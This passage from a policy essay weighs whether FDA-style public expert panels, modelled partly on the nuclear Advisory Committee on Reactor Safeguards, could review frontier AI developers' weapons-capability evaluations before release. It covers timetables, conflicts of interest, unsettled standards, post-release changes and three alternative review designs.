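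The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a closer model for an AI panel. It advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactor safety, and Congress gave it a permanent role in 1957. By law, it reviews applications to build and operate nuclear power plants, and its reports are public except where security classification prevents disclosure. The committee does much of its work in open session and closes the parts that involve security or trade secrets. Members usually agree on a letter, dissenters can add comments to it, and the commission's staff reply in writing.

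This arrangement keeps the general argument public even when some of the evidence is secret. It also provides the official reply that FDA committees lack. But reactors take years to license, so the committee has far more time than an AI panel would. A legal role also does not guarantee influence. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reduce the committee's functions to the minimum the law requires.

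Hazardous evidence usually justifies closing only part of a meeting. If nearly all the important evidence is hazardous, as it might be when testing whether a model can design a specific virus, a public session would add little and a panel with security clearances would be better.

#### Speed

The FDA's timetable starts 55 business days (11 weeks) before a meeting. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its index of AI capabilities. If a company waited 11 weeks, a competitor could overtake its model before the panel met. The company would also have a strong reason to avoid a voluntary panel that its competitors ignored.

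The FDA's 11-week timetable is too long to use for every new model. But much of that time is spent writing documents and arguing over redactions, and developers already write a system card before release. A panel with standing members, cleared in advance, could work to a shorter timetable.

| Business days before the meeting | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 | Company gives members its document and gives the evaluator access to the model |
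| 10 | Evaluator finishes testing and sends its document to members and the company |
| 7 | Government office settles the redactions |
| 5 | Government office publishes both public versions |
| 0 | Panel meets and votes |

Twenty business days, or four weeks, would just fit within the 30 days that the June 2026 executive order gives the government to review powerful models. The evaluator would have ten business days with the model, as METR did with Claude Opus 5.5. The public would have five business days to read the documents, compared with two at the FDA.

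Under the shorter timetable, panel members would have less time with the evaluator's document than FDA committee members get. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six. A panel that found a similar gap in the evidence would have to vote without that evidence or ask for more time.

The panel also would not need to meet about every model. A small model that scores far below its predecessor on weapons tests raises no new questions. A meeting would make sense when a model is the first to approach a threshold, when the company has changed the threshold, or when the company and the evaluator disagree. Even if the panel met for every model that took the lead on Epoch's index, it would probably meet fewer than ten times a year.

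#### Experts with ties to developers

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to work for them or hope to. Others own shares or rely on a company for research funding and free access to models. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave the panel without the people who best understand the tests.

The panel has to judge whether a model can replace a weapons scientist, so it needs biologists, chemists and statisticians at least as much as AI specialists. Many of those experts have never worked for an AI company, which makes conflicts of interest a smaller problem than they first appear. The FDA's experience also suggests a workable compromise, in which people with an exclusive tie to the developer can answer questions but not vote.

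The Digital Health Advisory Committee's 2025 meeting is somewhat encouraging, because the FDA issued no conflict-of-interest waivers for it, although one member had spent about five years working with mental health start-ups. However, the agency classed the meeting as a matter "of general applicability", meaning that it affected a group of companies rather than one company's product, and federal ethics rules are more lenient about such matters. A vote on Company C's model would require stricter screening. The invited speakers at the 2025 meeting did not go through formal screening, and one disclosed an interest in the therapy chatbot Therabot.

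A government choosing a panel might pick people who share its view of AI. Current arrangements have a similar problem, since developers judge their own models and choose their outside evaluators. A government panel would at least have a published list of members and their interests.

#### Unsettled standards

A drug trial has a control group, a planned outcome and often decades of similar trials for comparison. Methods for testing whether an AI model could help someone make a new weapon are much less established. Moderna's flu trial had numerical success criteria, but in the illustration, nobody has agreed how much worse than a specialist a model must be before it no longer counts as a substitute.

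A vote on such weak evidence could look more precise than it is. Members might also interpret the question differently, as FDA advisers did on camizestrant. One might have in mind an ordinary biology graduate, and another a well-funded state laboratory.

Without a panel, the developer still has to make the same judgement with the same tests. An unsettled standard is a reason to get more opinions, and public disagreement among experts would show customers and governments how uncertain the judgement is. Because there is no agreed standard, the panel should vote on whether the evidence supports a stated claim, not on whether the model is "safe", and members should explain what standard they applied.

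#### Changes after the vote

A company can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards after release, and people can find new ways to use it. At the 2025 committee meeting, the psychiatrist Wayne Goodman asked how often companies should revalidate systems that change continuously. According to the FDA's summary, Diana Zuckerman, the critic of the agency's 2025 expert panels, replied that evaluating such systems was nearly impossible, especially with the FDA's limited resources.

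For medical devices, the FDA partly addresses this problem by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it expects to make and how it will manage them. Following this idea, both parties in the illustration are asked which updates should reopen the question. New tools that let a model run laboratory software might qualify, but a change in its tone would not. The plan cannot cover unforeseen uses, so the company would still have to monitor the model after release.

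At the same meeting, Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that once the FDA authorises an autonomous device, its maker may use that decision to avoid liability when someone is harmed. An AI company could use a favourable panel vote in the same way. The panel could reduce this risk by stating that its vote covers one version and one threshold and does not certify the model as safe, but the company's lawyers would probably cite the vote anyway.

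#### No agency has to decide

A drug company cooperates with a committee because it needs the FDA's approval. A US AI developer needs no such approval, so a panel without legal power would depend on the developer's cooperation. The developer could refuse to take part, withhold a bad result or release the model before the panel voted.

The FDA's version of the process would not work for frontier AI evaluations, because the advice would have no official recipient with a duty to act. If the developer convened the panel itself, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would not apply, so the developer could choose the members, close the meeting and keep the documents confidential.

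A voluntary panel could still be useful if the company committed in advance to a date, a set of questions and a public reply, as Company C does. Breaking that commitment would be embarrassing but legal. The commitment would be most credible if several developers made it together, because none would then be delayed relative to the others. Six large companies were willing to sign a common promise about outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, though they may not keep it.

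A panel might fit better under the June 2026 order. If the Cato Institute is right that officials already influence when companies release models, a panel would have a decision to advise on, even without a formal licence. Officials would have to publish their criteria and accept that experts might disagree with them in public. They have little reason to volunteer for that, and the FDA's recent record suggests that an agency free to decide whether to hold a panel meeting will often skip it.

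### Three alternatives

A full public panel before release is not the only way to get outside experts' views. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| | Public panel before release | Cleared panel with a public report | Review after release | Public review of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can affect the first release | Yes | Yes | No | Only through the tests that the company uses |
| Can examine hazardous evidence | In closed session | Yes | If the company or government allows it | Seldom needs to |
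| Public can follow the argument | Mostly | Only through the report | Depends on the reviewer | Yes |
| Time pressure | High | High | Low | Low |
| Nearest example | FDA drug committee | Biosecurity board | METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Digital Health Advisory Committee |

A cleared panel could see everything and would need less redaction, which might save a few days before the meeting. But the public would have to trust its report. The panel could earn some of that trust by publishing each member's vote, any dissent and the number of pages withheld. Without these, readers would learn little more from a short statement that experts had found the evidence adequate than they do from a system card.

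Review after release gives experts time to find mistakes such as the missing survey response in Anthropic's report. It works best for a model that runs only on the company's computers, because the company can tighten the filters or withdraw the model if reviewers find a serious problem. It works much less well for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the company cannot recall the copies.

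A public review of methods would be the easiest to start. A panel could meet once or twice a year to discuss how many teams a trial needs, how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, and how to decide that a model can replace an expert. The panel would not need any one company's secrets, its members would face fewer direct conflicts of interest, and no model release would have to wait for its review. The Digital Health Advisory Committee already works roughly this way. In 2025 it scheduled about three hours for the FDA's questions, far more than the camizestrant panel had for discussion, and people could send the agency written comments for a month afterwards.

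A panel that only recommends evaluation methods would not see a company's results, so it could not catch a company that followed every recommendation and still misread them. But a panel that reviews individual models would struggle without agreed methods, because its members would use much of their limited time arguing about how large a trial should be. It would therefore be better to begin with methods and have a security-cleared panel review the few models that come close to a weapons threshold. The cleared panel could discuss statistics and test design in public, and close the session only when members need to discuss the dangerous material itself.
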